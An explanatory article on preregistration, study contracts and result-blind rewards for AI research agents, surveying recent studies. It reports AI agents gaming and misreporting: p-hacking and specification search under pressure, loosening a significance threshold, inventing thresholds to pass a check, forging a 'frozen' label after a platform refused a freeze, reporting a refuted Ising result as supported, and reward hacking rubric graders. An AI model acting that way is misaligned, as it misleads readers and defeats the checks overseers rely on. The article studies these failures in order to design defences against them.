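# Preregistration and result-blind rewards for AI research agents

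## What preregistration and result-blind rewards are

Preregistration means recording a study's hypothesis, methods and analysis in a fixed, dated form before seeing the results. A result-blind reward (a publication, a grant, a score in training) depends on the question a study asks and on how well it is designed and carried out, but not on what it finds. Human scientists developed both because journals and employers prefer positive findings, and researchers who need positive findings tend to produce them. The same problem now arises with AI systems that do research.

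A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and reports experiments with little human help. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), uses a slightly looser definition: any system built on a language model that carries out at least one stage of research and picks its own next action within that stage. The stages run from generating ideas and reading the literature, through designing and running experiments, to drafting the paper and reviewing it.

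The tasks people give these agents vary widely. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, describe a researcher who puts some datasets in a folder, tells the agent to study the minimum wage, and either names the exact statistical method or just asks for something interesting. They cite a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, said they regularly used coding agents. In some projects, agents do far more of the work. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, report that AI can now produce policy evaluation papers end to end. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a twelve-week trial in which people at 35 laboratories set topics and budgets while the agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work.

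A research agent can be rewarded in two ways. The first is through training, in which a developer scores the agent's output and adjusts the underlying model to make higher-scoring behaviour more common. If striking findings score higher, training reinforces whatever produced them, whether that was a good hypothesis or selective reporting. The second is through the credit or computing power that people give to finished work when they decide which reports to publish and which lines of experiment to extend. These decisions don't change the model, but they can distort the published record just as much. For example, a laboratory that runs twenty agents and keeps only the report with the most impressive number has selected on the result, even if none of the agents did anything wrong.

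### Significance tests, and what searching does to them

Much of this research relies on significance tests. The researcher assumes that there is no effect (the null hypothesis) and computes a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if that assumption were true. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as significant. The false-positive rate is how often a procedure reports an effect when there is none. For a single valid test at the 5% level, it is 5%. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study with 64 people in each of two groups has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. With 20 people in each group, the chance is about one in three.

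A null result is one that does not show the effect looked for. How much it tells us depends on the study's power. The study with 20 per group would miss a real effect of that size two times out of three. Language models can overstate what a null result shows. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model the summary of a null result from a study too small to be conclusive, and asked for the strongest positive case it could make. A second model judged the conclusion wrong in all 30 responses, compared with 1 of 30 when the request was worded neutrally. Mostly the model had concluded that there was no effect, rather than inventing one, when the data could not settle the question.

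The 5% false-positive guarantee applies to a single analysis. If there is no true effect and an agent runs 20 independent analyses, each has a 95% chance of correctly coming out null, so the chance of at least one false "finding" is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The chance is usually lower for 20 variants of one regression on a single dataset, because the analyses overlap, but an agent can run more than 20, which raises it.

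The effect on a whole literature is worse than one would expect from the 64%. If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, one fixed test of each, at 80% power, yields 80 true findings and 45 false ones. Twenty independent tries at each yield at most 100 true findings and about 580 false ones.

Gunsilius and colleagues state that a valid p-value for an analysis q fixed in advance satisfies Pr(p_q ≤ α) ≤ α for any threshold α whenever the null hypothesis holds. If the agent picks q after inspecting the data, the relevant probability is Pr(p_q ≤ α | the agent picked q), which can be much larger than α. In their minimum-wage example, the agent looks at teenagers and adults and reports on whichever group shows the larger response. Its code is correct and it describes the analysis accurately, but the p-value is invalid because the agent used the same data to choose the question and to answer it. This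 problem doesn't depend on the agent's intent, although asking for a "compelling" finding makes it worse. On simulated data with no effects, four frontier agents given that request reported significant results more than half the time.

### P-hacking, overclaiming and fabrication

P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes a popular version in which a researcher finds no effect in the whole sample, then tests subgroups such as women, the young or Republicans. AI agents can suggest similar practices. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Meta to help staff with randomised comparisons of product versions. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended steps such as removing the data from unfavourable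 days.

In machine learning, the search tends to be over benchmarks and metrics. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk on tests of two open-source systems, lists pitfalls that include picking easier benchmarks, peeking at test data during training, misusing metrics and selecting results after the fact. Human researchers did all of this too, but it took them hours of work. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) points out that coding agents have made such exploration fast and easy, and that an agent can rewrite the code itself, whereas an economist would have chosen from a menu of regressors. Even an innocuous-sounding instruction to try "alternative defensible approaches" can produce what *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls "specification search laundered through the language of analytical robustness".

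A closely related practice is hypothesising after the results are known, which the psychologist Norbert Kerr named in 1998. The researcher presents something the data suggested as if it had been predicted beforehand. Exploratory analysis, meaning analysis chosen after seeing the data, is legitimate and produces many hypotheses, but it is wrong to present it as a test.

An agent can overclaim without searching through analyses for a favorable result. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told two coding agents to select, among defensible approaches, the result closest to a given hypothesis. The estimates hardly changed, but one agent's written conclusions supported the hypothesis almost every time, in one run by loosening the significance threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10. Anyone who checked only the estimates would have concluded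 that the instruction had almost no effect.

Fabrication is reporting a result that no run produced. Rerunning the code exposes fabrication but misses p-hacking, because a p-hacked number is real and the code will produce it again. A registered plan exposes unplanned analyses, but an invented number can still match the plan. To catch fabrication, an auditor needs the random seeds or execution traces of the original run. Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of 24 working systems released these, though 83% released code.

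### From trial registries to Registered Reports

Medicine adopted registration first. The United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials, in 2000. In 2004 the editors of the leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered by the time the first patient enrolled, and in 2007 Congress widened the legal duty to register and added a duty to post results. The main worry was that a company could run several trials and publish only the favourable ones. A register lets outsiders count the unpublished trials.

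Psychologists came to preregistration through concern about p-hacking. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated four common and seemingly innocent choices, such as adding participants after a first look at the data, and showed that together they raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 61%. From 2013, the Center for Open Science, an American non-profit, gave researchers a public site where they could file dated plans.

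A filed plan does not oblige anyone to publish null results, and journals usually don't publish them. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, examined about 100,000 articles from more than 150 political science journals. Fewer than 2% of the articles that used statistical methods reported only null findings in the abstract.

The Registered Report, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, addresses both problems. At Stage 1 the authors submit the question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, and reviewers judge these before the main data exist. If the plan passes, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. The authors then run the study. At Stage 2 the reviewers check that the authors followed the plan, that the study passed its quality tests and that the conclusions follow from the evidence, but they may not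 reject the paper because of its results. Null results are far more common in Registered Reports than in ordinary articles.

After a 2023 seminar on search and recommender systems, Bauer, Carterette and colleagues proposed a looser arrangement called results-blind reviewing in *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education* (2023). Reviewers see the theory, hypotheses and plans of a finished study but not its results. This removes their preference for improved performance, but authors who have already seen their results can still shape the plan to fit them. A trial registry commits researchers to a plan in advance but does not change what they are rewarded for.

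### A specimen registration

Vaccaro's *Preregister Experiments with AI Agents* argues for registering experiments that use AI agents as participants, because runs are cheap and the number of possible set-ups grows rapidly. The same reasons apply when the agent is the experimenter. A complete registration for a small machine-learning experiment might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Label smoothing (training a network toward about 90% confidence in the correct label instead of 100%) raises test accuracy on CIFAR-100, a public set of 60,000 small images in 100 classes. |
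| Data | 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation, 10,000 for testing. The agent opens the test set once, after the last run ends. |
| Conditions | The agent trains ResNet-18, a standard small network, for 200 passes through the data, with smoothing and without. Both versions get the same search over three learning rates, on validation images, with seeds that the main runs do not reuse. |
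| Measure | Percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly after the final pass. |
| Sample and power | 16 random seeds, one run of each version per seed. Pilot runs on validation images put the standard deviation of the paired difference at 0.5 percentage points, so 16 pairs detect a true gain of 0.5 points about 96% of the time. |
| Analysis plan | 95% confidence interval for the mean paired difference, from a paired t-test. |
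| Decision rule | For the hypothesis: the whole interval lies above zero. Against: the interval reaches zero or below and ends short of +0.5 points. Anything else is inconclusive. |
| Stopping rule | The agent stops at 16 pairs and compares no accuracies before then. It repeats a crashed run with the same seed and drops none. |
| Outcome-neutral criterion | The network without smoothing averages at least 75% accuracy. |
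| Positive control | Four extra runs without the usual random cropping and flipping of training images. Accuracy must fall by at least 3 points. |
| Exploratory analysis | Accuracy by class. The write-up labels it exploratory. |
| Deviations | The agent logs each change with a date and a reason. |
| Record | The plan and code sit in a time-stamped store that the agent cannot edit. |

The phrase "after the final pass" rules out reporting the best of 200 passes, which would give the agent 200 chances at a good number. An outcome-neutral criterion is a quality test that a study can pass or fail regardless of its main result. A positive control is a condition with a known effect, used to check that the set-up can detect one. A control with an effect this large shows only that the pipeline works. The power calculation estimates whether the experiment could detect a half-point effect.

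The decision rule makes a null result meaningful. If label smoothing has no effect and the pilot estimate is about right, this design gives a definite "against" more than nine times in ten. A registration that contained only the sentence "we will test whether label smoothing helps image classifiers" would leave open the dataset, the network, the measure, the stopping point and the number of seeds. Even two options for each would allow 32 different experiments. Under a result-blind reward, a grader could score the full registration before the first run and afterwards check only that the agent followed it.

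### A test of coding agents

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents will p-hack under pressure. They gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the data from four published political science studies with null or nearly null results. The 640 sessions covered every combination of two framings of the research and four levels of pressure for a significant result. If the sessions were split evenly, there were ten for each combination of agent, dataset, framing and pressure level.

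According to Balani and Panda's summary, both agents gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts and refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. But when the request was worded differently, the agents searched systematically through specifications, and their estimates were more inflated where the research design left more choices open.

The refusals are encouraging, but they are a weak safeguard because they depend on how the request is phrased. The link with flexibility may be the more useful finding, since a registered plan removes that flexibility. The experiment varied the requests but did not train or reward the agents for significant results, so it doesn't show what a standing reward for positive findings would do.

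People hold roughly five views on how to constrain and reward research agents. Some would make agents commit to a hypothesis, an analysis and a stopping rule before they run anything. Some would reward the design whatever the result, and others would reward agents for predicting their results accurately. Some would let agents search freely and have statisticians correct for the search afterwards. Others think that the purpose of research is to produce results and that rewards should depend on them. Much of the disagreement is about six questions: whether people and agents keep to what they registered, whether equal credit for null results stops fabrication and overclaiming, when a null result deserves a reward, how many findings agents miss by following a fixed plan, how well agents predict their own experiments, and whether an agent can learn what is worth testing if it isn't rewarded for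 results.

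## The case for making agents commit before they run anything

People who want agents to commit in advance point out that searching through analyses now takes little effort, and that readers of the finished report usually can't count the ones the agent discarded. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) expect automated research to amplify p-hacking "by orders of magnitude" and to produce confirmations faster than peer review can absorb them.

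They also see an opportunity to enforce preregistration. Human preregistration relies largely on trust, since nobody can lock researchers' computers until they file a plan. An agent acts only through tools that someone else's software provides, and that software can block an experiment until the agent files a plan. Ding and colleagues point to a precedent for such machine-readable records. The Robot Scientist, an automated system for yeast genetics described in 2004, logged its hypotheses and their origins in a form that others could audit. Agents built on language models mostly no longer do this.

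### Why a rule fixed in advance helps

Kasy and Spiess (2024), in *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*, show that plans become useful when somebody else has to act on a researcher's report, wants something different from what she wants, and cannot see everything she saw. Their examples are a drug company facing a regulator and an author facing an editor. A research agent and its reader also fit this description if training or selection has favoured positive findings. A rational researcher working alone gains nothing by committing to a plan, because she has no reason to cheat herself.

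The model has two players, an analyst and a decision-maker, and four steps:

1. The decision-maker announces a rule a(M, X_I, I), which fixes the decision for every possible message M and every possible report.
2. The analyst, who has private knowledge about which effects are likely and which data will exist, sends the message M. A pre-analysis plan is a message of this kind.
3. The analyst sees the available results X_J, where J is the list of results that exist, and picks a part of that list, I, to report.
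4. The decision-maker sees M, I and X_I, and applies the rule.

The analyst always wants the higher decision, such as "reject the null hypothesis", and can leave out results but cannot alter the ones reported. Because the decision-maker does not know which experiments were run, the analyst can explain any missing result by saying that the experiment never ran.

Suppose two sites each estimate the same effect with a standard error of 1. Site 1 succeeds in running its experiment 90% of the time and site 2 half of the time. The decision-maker wants a 5% test of whether the effect is positive. Working the example through for no effect, and for a true effect of two standard errors, gives these figures:

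| Decision-maker's rule | Declares an effect when there is none | Detects a true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test whatever the analyst reports | 7.5% | 73% |
| Require both sites, pooled | 2.3% | 40% |
| Use site 1 only | 4.5% | 57% |
| Let the analyst name the sites first, then require all of them | 4.8% | 72% |

Under the first rule, the analyst reports site 1, site 2 or the pooled figure, whichever looks best. The problem gets worse as the number of results grows. With ten sites, Kasy and Spiess find that this rule rejects a true null hypothesis about half the time. Requiring results from every site prevents this selection, but in their ten-site version all ten are available only about 2% of the time, so the test almost never detects anything. The plan in the last row keeps nearly all the power of the first rule without the extra false positives, because the analyst knows which sites ran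 and has to name them before seeing their numbers.

The best rule takes the same form for any number of results. The analyst registers a test t(X) that would be valid if all the data arrived. The decision-maker then fills the gaps in the report with the values least favourable to the analyst, so the decision is the lowest value of t(X′) among all complete datasets X′ that agree with the reported results. Hiding a result can then never help the analyst, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate on the full data still has a rate of at most 5% when the analyst reports selectively. Kasy and Spiess also prove that without a message sent in advance, the decision-maker can make no use of the analyst's private knowledge, because an analyst who describes that knowledge only after seeing the data will describe whatever suits the result.

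Both conditions of the argument can fail. If the analyst and the decision-maker want the same thing, the analyst can choose the test after seeing the data without making the decision worse. This assumes the analyst makes no statistical mistakes, unlike the agent in Gunsilius and colleagues' minimum-wage example. And if the decision-maker knows which results exist, she can demand all of them and reject any incomplete report. This is hard to arrange with people, but it may be feasible for an agent that does all its work in logged software, and supporters of free search rely on that possibility.

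The model assumes that analysts don't lie about the data, so it doesn't address fabrication. Kasy and Spiess also leave out the effort of writing plans, the reviewers who might ask for more results, and the reputation an analyst could lose over repeated dealings. Economists who run experiments often complain about the effort, but it probably matters less here, since an agent can draft a detailed plan in minutes.

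A simple plan loses little statistical power when the data are sure to arrive, but it loses more when some may be missing. Kasy and Spiess calibrated an example to 208 academics' forecasts about an experiment on what motivates people to keep pressing buttons. When the analyst knew that two treatments would yield data, the best possible test detected an effect 52% of the time and a standard textbook test 50%. When one treatment had a 50% chance of yielding data and the other 70%, the figures fell to 32% and 26%. An agent whose runs may crash should therefore register how the test will change if they do.

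### A public register of AI hypotheses

Bisht and colleagues would require AI scientists to enter their hypotheses in a central, machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test begins. They think registration has spread slowly outside clinical trials because it makes extra work for research teams. An agent's software could register the hypotheses with one automatic call to the repository, and anyone who wanted to skip the step would have to remove it on purpose.

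The repository would also be useful as training data. Published papers mostly leave out failures, so models trained on them learn little about what does not work. Bisht and colleagues cite an experiment on predicting chemical reactions in which a model started at 52.9% accuracy. Reinforcement learning on 22 successful reactions and 748 artificial failures raised this to 58.6%, while ordinary training on the 22 successes alone reached 54.9%. With 220 successes, however, ordinary training did better, so records of failure seem to be most useful where successes are rare.

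A register would also show how often agents propose the same hypotheses. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models for new hypotheses to extend 50 materials science papers. By their measure, ten hypotheses from one model contained about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models contained only 3.6. Laboratories that use different models may therefore be testing much the same hypotheses without knowing it, and some of those tests will come out positive by chance.

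No such repository exists yet, and Bisht and colleagues concede that agreement and compliance would be hard to get. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template for studies whose subjects are agents. It fixes the model version, settings and exact prompts, and requires researchers to disclose their pilot tests. A repository for experiments run by agents would need the same information as well as a hypothesis, because changing the prompt can change the analysis.

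Easy registration also has a drawback. An agent could register a thousand false hypotheses, test each one properly, and publish the fifty or so that came out significant by chance. Anyone could find the other 950 entries, which is better than the present situation, but reviewers would have to look them up and correct for them.

### A platform that blocks unregistered experiments

A developer can build a preregistration gate into an agent's software without the whole field agreeing to it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Research-Native by Construction*, describe AFS (Agent for Science), a platform on which agents carry out projects lasting tens of hours with a person only occasionally present. They argue that a developer can put a rule such as "register before you run" in three places: the prompt, a check after the run, or the software that launches experiments. If the rule is in the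 prompt, a model under pressure to finish tends to restate it and then work around it. A check after the run finds the violation too late to undo the experiment. AFS puts the rule in the launch software, which will not start an experiment unless a frozen registration exists.

AFS divides the work among specialised agents. One writes the plan, including the conditions that would settle each question, and freezes it. Freezing stores a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Before anything runs, the software compares the experiment's settings with the registered ones, entry by entry. An agent may amend a frozen plan if it gives a reason, and the old version stays on record. The agent that runs the experiment does not judge the hypothesis, and the software counts how many registered conditions are backed by evidence.

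Wang and colleagues report that AFS at one stage required a numeric threshold in every plan, so that each hypothesis could fail. An agent working on a historical topic with nothing to measure made up a threshold, saying that a gap of 30 years would weaken the hypothesis and a gap of 20 years would refute it, and the plan passed. They conclude that when a check requires plans to take a certain form, agents produce that form.

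Wang and colleagues changed the requirement in two ways. A plan may now state its condition as an observable sentence, for example that the evidence must separate three competing explanations, so a plan on a topic without numbers no longer needs a numerical threshold. If a plan does contain a threshold, the agent must record where the number came from or replace it with a qualitative condition. The first change removes the reason to invent a number. The second is weaker, because an agent can also invent a source, and someone still has to judge whether the source is good. Wang and colleagues do not measure how often agents still invent thresholds.

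Another agent tried to freeze a manuscript whose reviewer had asked for revisions. When AFS refused, the agent saved the file again with a label marking it as frozen, and recorded that it did so because the proper route had rejected its request. AFS now refuses files saved with that label and strips the label from files that arrive by other routes. The forgery also lacked the timestamp and the copy in a separate folder that a real freeze leaves.

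The gate can also penalise honest work. One agent reported evidence for twelve registered conditions but put the question number in front of each condition's name. The software accepted only exact matches, so it counted zero conditions as met, although the agent had reported eleven out of twelve. Nobody noticed until the writing agent, two stages later, refused to write a paper without supporting evidence. AFS now gives agents the exact names beforehand and lists them again if a name fails to match.

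### A hypothesis the platform refuted

The most instructive case is a study of the Ising model, a standard mathematical model of a magnet. The two-dimensional model loses its magnetism above a critical temperature, which has been known exactly since Lars Onsager's work of 1944 and is 2.269185 in the model's units. The agents registered the hypotheses that their simulations would come within two standard errors of Onsager's value under a named, weighted method of fitting the data, and that the study would need no more than two hours of computing.

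They ran 800 simulations overnight, which took 8.85 hours, so the hypothesis about computing time failed. The weighted fit gave 2.268776, which is 2.8 standard errors from the true value, so the hypothesis about temperature failed too. An unweighted fit of the same data gave 2.269287, which is 1.2 standard errors away. The first full draft reported the temperature hypothesis as supported because it described the weighted fit but gave the number from the unweighted one.

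Four rounds of automated review missed the mismatch, but a person caught it. The platform then produced a figure with both fits and changed its verdict to refuted, because the registration named the weighted method. The registration settled the question only after someone had noticed the switch, since nobody could then claim that the unweighted fit had been the plan all along. Wang and colleagues conclude that a registration has to fix the method of analysis as well as the threshold. If this registration had said only "within two standard errors", either verdict would have complied.

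Later that month the agents repeated the study on smaller grids. Time-stamps prove that one agent derived the theoretical value and froze it about two minutes before another began simulating. This time theory and simulation agreed, with a gap of 0.4 standard errors, but the test was much easier to pass because the standard error was about 44 times larger. The new estimate could have been about thirty times as far from theory as the first one was and still have fallen within two standard errors.

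All this checking takes time. In one 131-minute round, the simulations took 26 minutes, while packaging the evidence, review, writing and coordination took 57. Wang and colleagues accept that this is heavy for problems where a wrong answer would be obvious anyway. They report no benchmark and have not run the same questions without the gates, so nobody knows how much the gates contributed to the agents' good conduct. Every result for which the model was recorded came from the DeepSeek V4 family. The rules also don't prevent a badly designed study, such as one that selects a model and validates it on the same sample.

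### Checking a study against what was approved

A filed plan is of little use if the program that eventually runs was never tied to it. Someone may approve one version of a study and a later edit to a settings file may quietly produce another. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose a study contract to close this gap. The contract is a fixed record with eight parts, which they write as C = (Q, D, A, M, R, O, H, Π):

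- Q: the question, and how far the claim may reach
- D: the exact data
- A: the arms, meaning the conditions that the study compares
- M: the measures and decision rules
- R: the list of expected runs
- O: the evidence that each claim requires
- H: the record of who approved the study
- Π: the changes the agent may make without asking again, so that the contract freezes a policy for adapting and not every step

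The agent can read the contract and propose revisions, but only a person whose identity the system has confirmed can approve them. The contract must also specify which changes count as scientific. For instance, batch size (the number of examples a network processes at a time) can alter how the network learns, even though it looks like an engineering setting.

The list of expected runs guards against a common way of inflating a result, which is to leave out failed runs. Suppose a contract lists 24 runs and 20 succeed. The final record must account for all 24, including the failures, and repeating a run does not add to the total. A reviewer who sees only the 20 successes may find them consistent, but if one method crashes on the random seeds where it would have done badly, its average over the remaining runs will be too favorable. The contract must therefore set a rule for missing runs in advance,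 though the rule need not divide every average by 24.

Waks and Glocker argue that no reviewer, however capable, can reliably judge from the finished study alone whether a claim is admissible. Suppose a package of results lacks a certain file. The claim is inadmissible under a contract that requires the file, but admissible under one that makes it optional. The package is identical in both cases, so a reviewer who sees only the package must give the same answer twice. The reviewer can abstain, but cannot reliably tell the two cases apart. Kasy and Spiess's decision-maker has the same problem when a result is missing and she does not know whether it ever existed.

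To see which faults reviewers could find without the contract, Waks and Glocker built eight study packages, each in a clean version and an altered one. A rule-based checker received the approved study along with the executed one. It blocked all eight altered versions and none of the clean ones. Eighteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged the packages one at a time, without the contract. They flagged 104 of the 144 altered cases, abstained on 32 and failed to return a usable answer on 8. Their success depended heavily on the fault:

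| Alteration | Judges that flagged it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Executed configuration does not match the approved specification | 18 |
| Compared methods had unequal seeds, budgets or stopping rules | 17 |
| Claim of general validity rests on internal data only | 17 |
| Files needed to reconstruct the study are incomplete | 17 |
| Workload differs materially from the approved one | 16 |
| A file's hash differs from the recorded one | 16 |
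| No statement of how the data were split and grouped | 2 |
| A required file of results is missing | 1 |

Nearly every judge noticed when the package contradicted itself, but the judges almost never flagged the two faults in which something was missing. That fits the argument about identical packages, but the instructions probably contributed too, since the judges were told that absence of evidence was not evidence of a defect and that they should abstain when they lacked information. No judge declared an altered package clean. On the clean packages, the judges raised one false alarm and abstained 63 times out of 144, so their main weakness was abstaining too often.

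The checker's perfect score means less than it seems to, because the checker had information that the judges lacked and applied to each package the specific rule for the fault that Waks and Glocker had planted there. They acknowledge both points and say that a fair comparison would give both sides the same facts. They also wrote all the cases themselves, and the eighteen judges looked at the same eight pairs, so the 144 judgments are not independent. The contract can show that the agents ran the approved study, but not that the study's conclusion is true. It can show the former only if the records are collected in a way that prevents the agent from rewriting them.

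The experiment also included no agent that was trying to score well. Waks and Glocker expect that an agent rewarded for claims that satisfy its contract might learn to propose narrow studies with trivial requirements. They suggest testing for this by holding the task and the required claim fixed, recording every attempt, and measuring scientific usefulness separately from compliance, but nobody has yet run that test.

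## The case for rewarding the design and not the result

Gates and contracts restrict what an agent can do, but they don't change what it gains from a positive finding. Supporters of result-blind rewards want to remove that gain. The editors of the journal *Neurobiology of Language* support Registered Reports on the grounds that researchers who get nothing extra for a positive result have no reason to extract a weak one from null data. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* argues that Registered Reports can realign scientists' incentives but preregistration alone cannot.

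Supporters also expect that scientists who can't earn credit through exciting findings will compete by asking important questions and designing good tests of them (*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*). This works only if the promise of credit still holds once the results are in. Editors at Stage 2 therefore can't reject a paper for its results or for new doubts about its methods or rationale (Chambers and Tzavella, *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, 2022). If new doubts were grounds for rejection, a reviewer who disliked the result could object to the method instead.

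### How much of the motive goes away

A simple mathematical model shows what a result-blind reward changes. Suppose a study costs the agent c to carry out and, if done honestly, gives a positive result with probability p. The agent earns R for a positive result and nothing for a null result. It could instead skip the study and invent a positive result. An auditor catches this with probability q, and the agent then loses F, which includes any reward it has to give back.

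Honest work earns pR − c on average, and faking earns R − qF. Faking therefore pays when

(1 − p)R + c > qF.

Under a result-blind reward, an honest agent receives R whatever it finds, so it earns R − c. Faking still earns R − qF, so it pays only when

c > qF.

With R = 1, p = 0.2 and c = 0.1, rewarding the design instead of the result lowers the expected penalty needed to deter faking from 0.9 to 0.1. If an agent caught faking loses only the reward (F = 1), the share of fakes the auditor must catch falls from 90% to 10%.

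The remaining 0.1 is the effort the work takes. The agent no longer has a reason to prefer a positive result, but it can still save that effort by skipping the experiment and inventing a result, positive or not.

The model also covers p-hacking. Suppose the agent has done the work and found a null, so c no longer affects its choice. If the reward requires a positive result, turning the null into a positive gains the agent the full reward of 1, and the expected penalty must exceed 1 to deter it. Under a result-blind reward the agent gains nothing by p-hacking, so even a tiny expected penalty is enough. This may be the best argument for rewarding the design, because auditors rarely catch p-hacking and a result-blind reward removes the incentive for it even when they miss it.

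Funders on a fixed budget would benefit less than these figures imply. Paying for every study costs five times as much as paying for the one in five that succeeds, so the reward per study would have to fall to 0.2. If the agent stood to lose only that amount, the auditor would need to catch half of the fakes. The model also leaves out careless studies, which take little effort and tend to produce nulls. It assumes that the agent weighs costs against penalties, whereas training simply reinforces any fake that the grader misses.

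Result-blind rewards therefore still need checks that agents carry out their studies. Expensive studies need more checks, because an agent has more reason to skip the work. One such check is the list of expected runs in Waks and Glocker's study contract. For physical laboratories, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes instruments that sign and time-stamp their raw measurements, so that a funder can demand proof that an experiment took place before paying for it.

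### Training a model on graded plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a language model to write research plans without running any of the experiments, so the reward was result-blind. They skipped the experiments because these are slow and expensive, and in medicine can be unsafe, rather than to prevent fabrication.

To create the training data, Goel and colleagues had one model extract up to three research goals from each published paper, each with a reference solution and a rubric listing 15 requirements that a good plan should meet. A second model cut each rubric to ten requirements and kept the best goal from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals from machine-learning conference papers, and they built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects. One goal is to find a way to improve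 the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. About half of its requirements repeat those stated in the goal, such as full automation. The rest cover things the goal doesn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

Qwen3-30B wrote the plans, and a frozen copy of it graded them. Self-grading can work here because the grader has the rubric and the reference solution, which the writer never sees, and checking a plan against a rubric is easier than writing the plan. For each requirement, the grader looked at the relevant part of the plan and listed which of seven general guidelines it broke, for example by being vague, poorly justified or needlessly expensive. A requirement counted as met only if that list was empty. The reward was the share of requirements met, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words. Goel and colleagues added the word limit because plans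 grew much longer in early runs. A longer plan covers more requirements, and language models tend to give long answers higher grades.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals, with three experts on each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. Where all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan on 31 goals and the original's on 2. The trained model's plans scored 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the original's. The experts usually found the trained model's plans sounder (73%) and more likely to lead to good outcomes (73%), but less often found them clearer to carry out (44%) or more feasible (36%). They also rated 84% of the rubric requirements as necessary for a good plan.

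A reward for design can therefore produce better designs, at least on paper. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study can't show whether a model trained this way would report its results more honestly. The rubrics may not be entirely blind to results either, because they come from published papers, and journals and conferences prefer methods that worked.

### Plans written to please the grader

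Rewarding the design gives the agent a reason to manipulate the plan instead of the data. In Goel and colleagues' training runs, the grader's scores kept rising, but after about step 120 the scores given by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer rose with them. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the grader's scores. Claude Sonnet 4 also rated the plans as less and less economical while the grader rated them as improving, which fits the experts' complaints about feasibility. Goel and colleagues used the version of the trained model from step 100.

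A plan can also score points by restating the question. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked a model which rubric requirements it could infer from the research goal alone. The model picked out 31% of the requirements in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning set and 34% in their preprint set. Some of this overlap is legitimate, because a plan should respect the constraints in the goal, but a model can meet such requirements by paraphrasing them. Wang and colleagues instead based each question on a paper's aims and background, and the requirements on its methods and experiments. This cut the share to 3.7%, though the model that judged this had also written the requirements.

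The most worrying evidence concerns medical and scientific questions rather than research plans. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubric scores and checked the grading with a panel of three stronger models. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the credit newly awarded by a weak grader early in training and 65% by the end. A strong grader kept the figure between 15% and 21%, but the rubrics were still a poor guide to quality. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78% when judging without it.

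Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Training made the answers more complete but less accurate and less relevant. A rubric for research plans could easily have the same fault. If it gives credit for mentioning a control, a power calculation and a stopping rule, a model can learn to mention all three in a plan for a study that could never answer its question.

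The experts in Goel and colleagues' study preferred the trained model overall, so this outcome isn't inevitable, and the word limit and early stopping probably helped prevent it. Their choice of grader was risky, though. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a Qwen3-30B model as a grader and found that it counted a requirement as met when the panel had rejected it in 37% of its medical judgments and 31% of its scientific ones. Goel and colleagues had noticed such leniency and reduced it by telling the grader to list a plan's weaknesses first.

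*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the grading rubric from the reward at each training step, so that the model can't tune its answers to a fixed list. Removing 30% to 50% of the rubric worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

A third remedy is to keep correcting the grader. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the first experiment of an AI safety project, with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 standing in for a human expert. Training on Haiku's own grades achieved 39% of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores, but further training made the plans worse. Retraining the grader at intervals on the expert's written comments on the latest plans achieved the full improvement with a tenth as many expert assessments. This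 result is the most relevant of the three because the task was writing research plans, although a human expert may be harder to imitate than another model.

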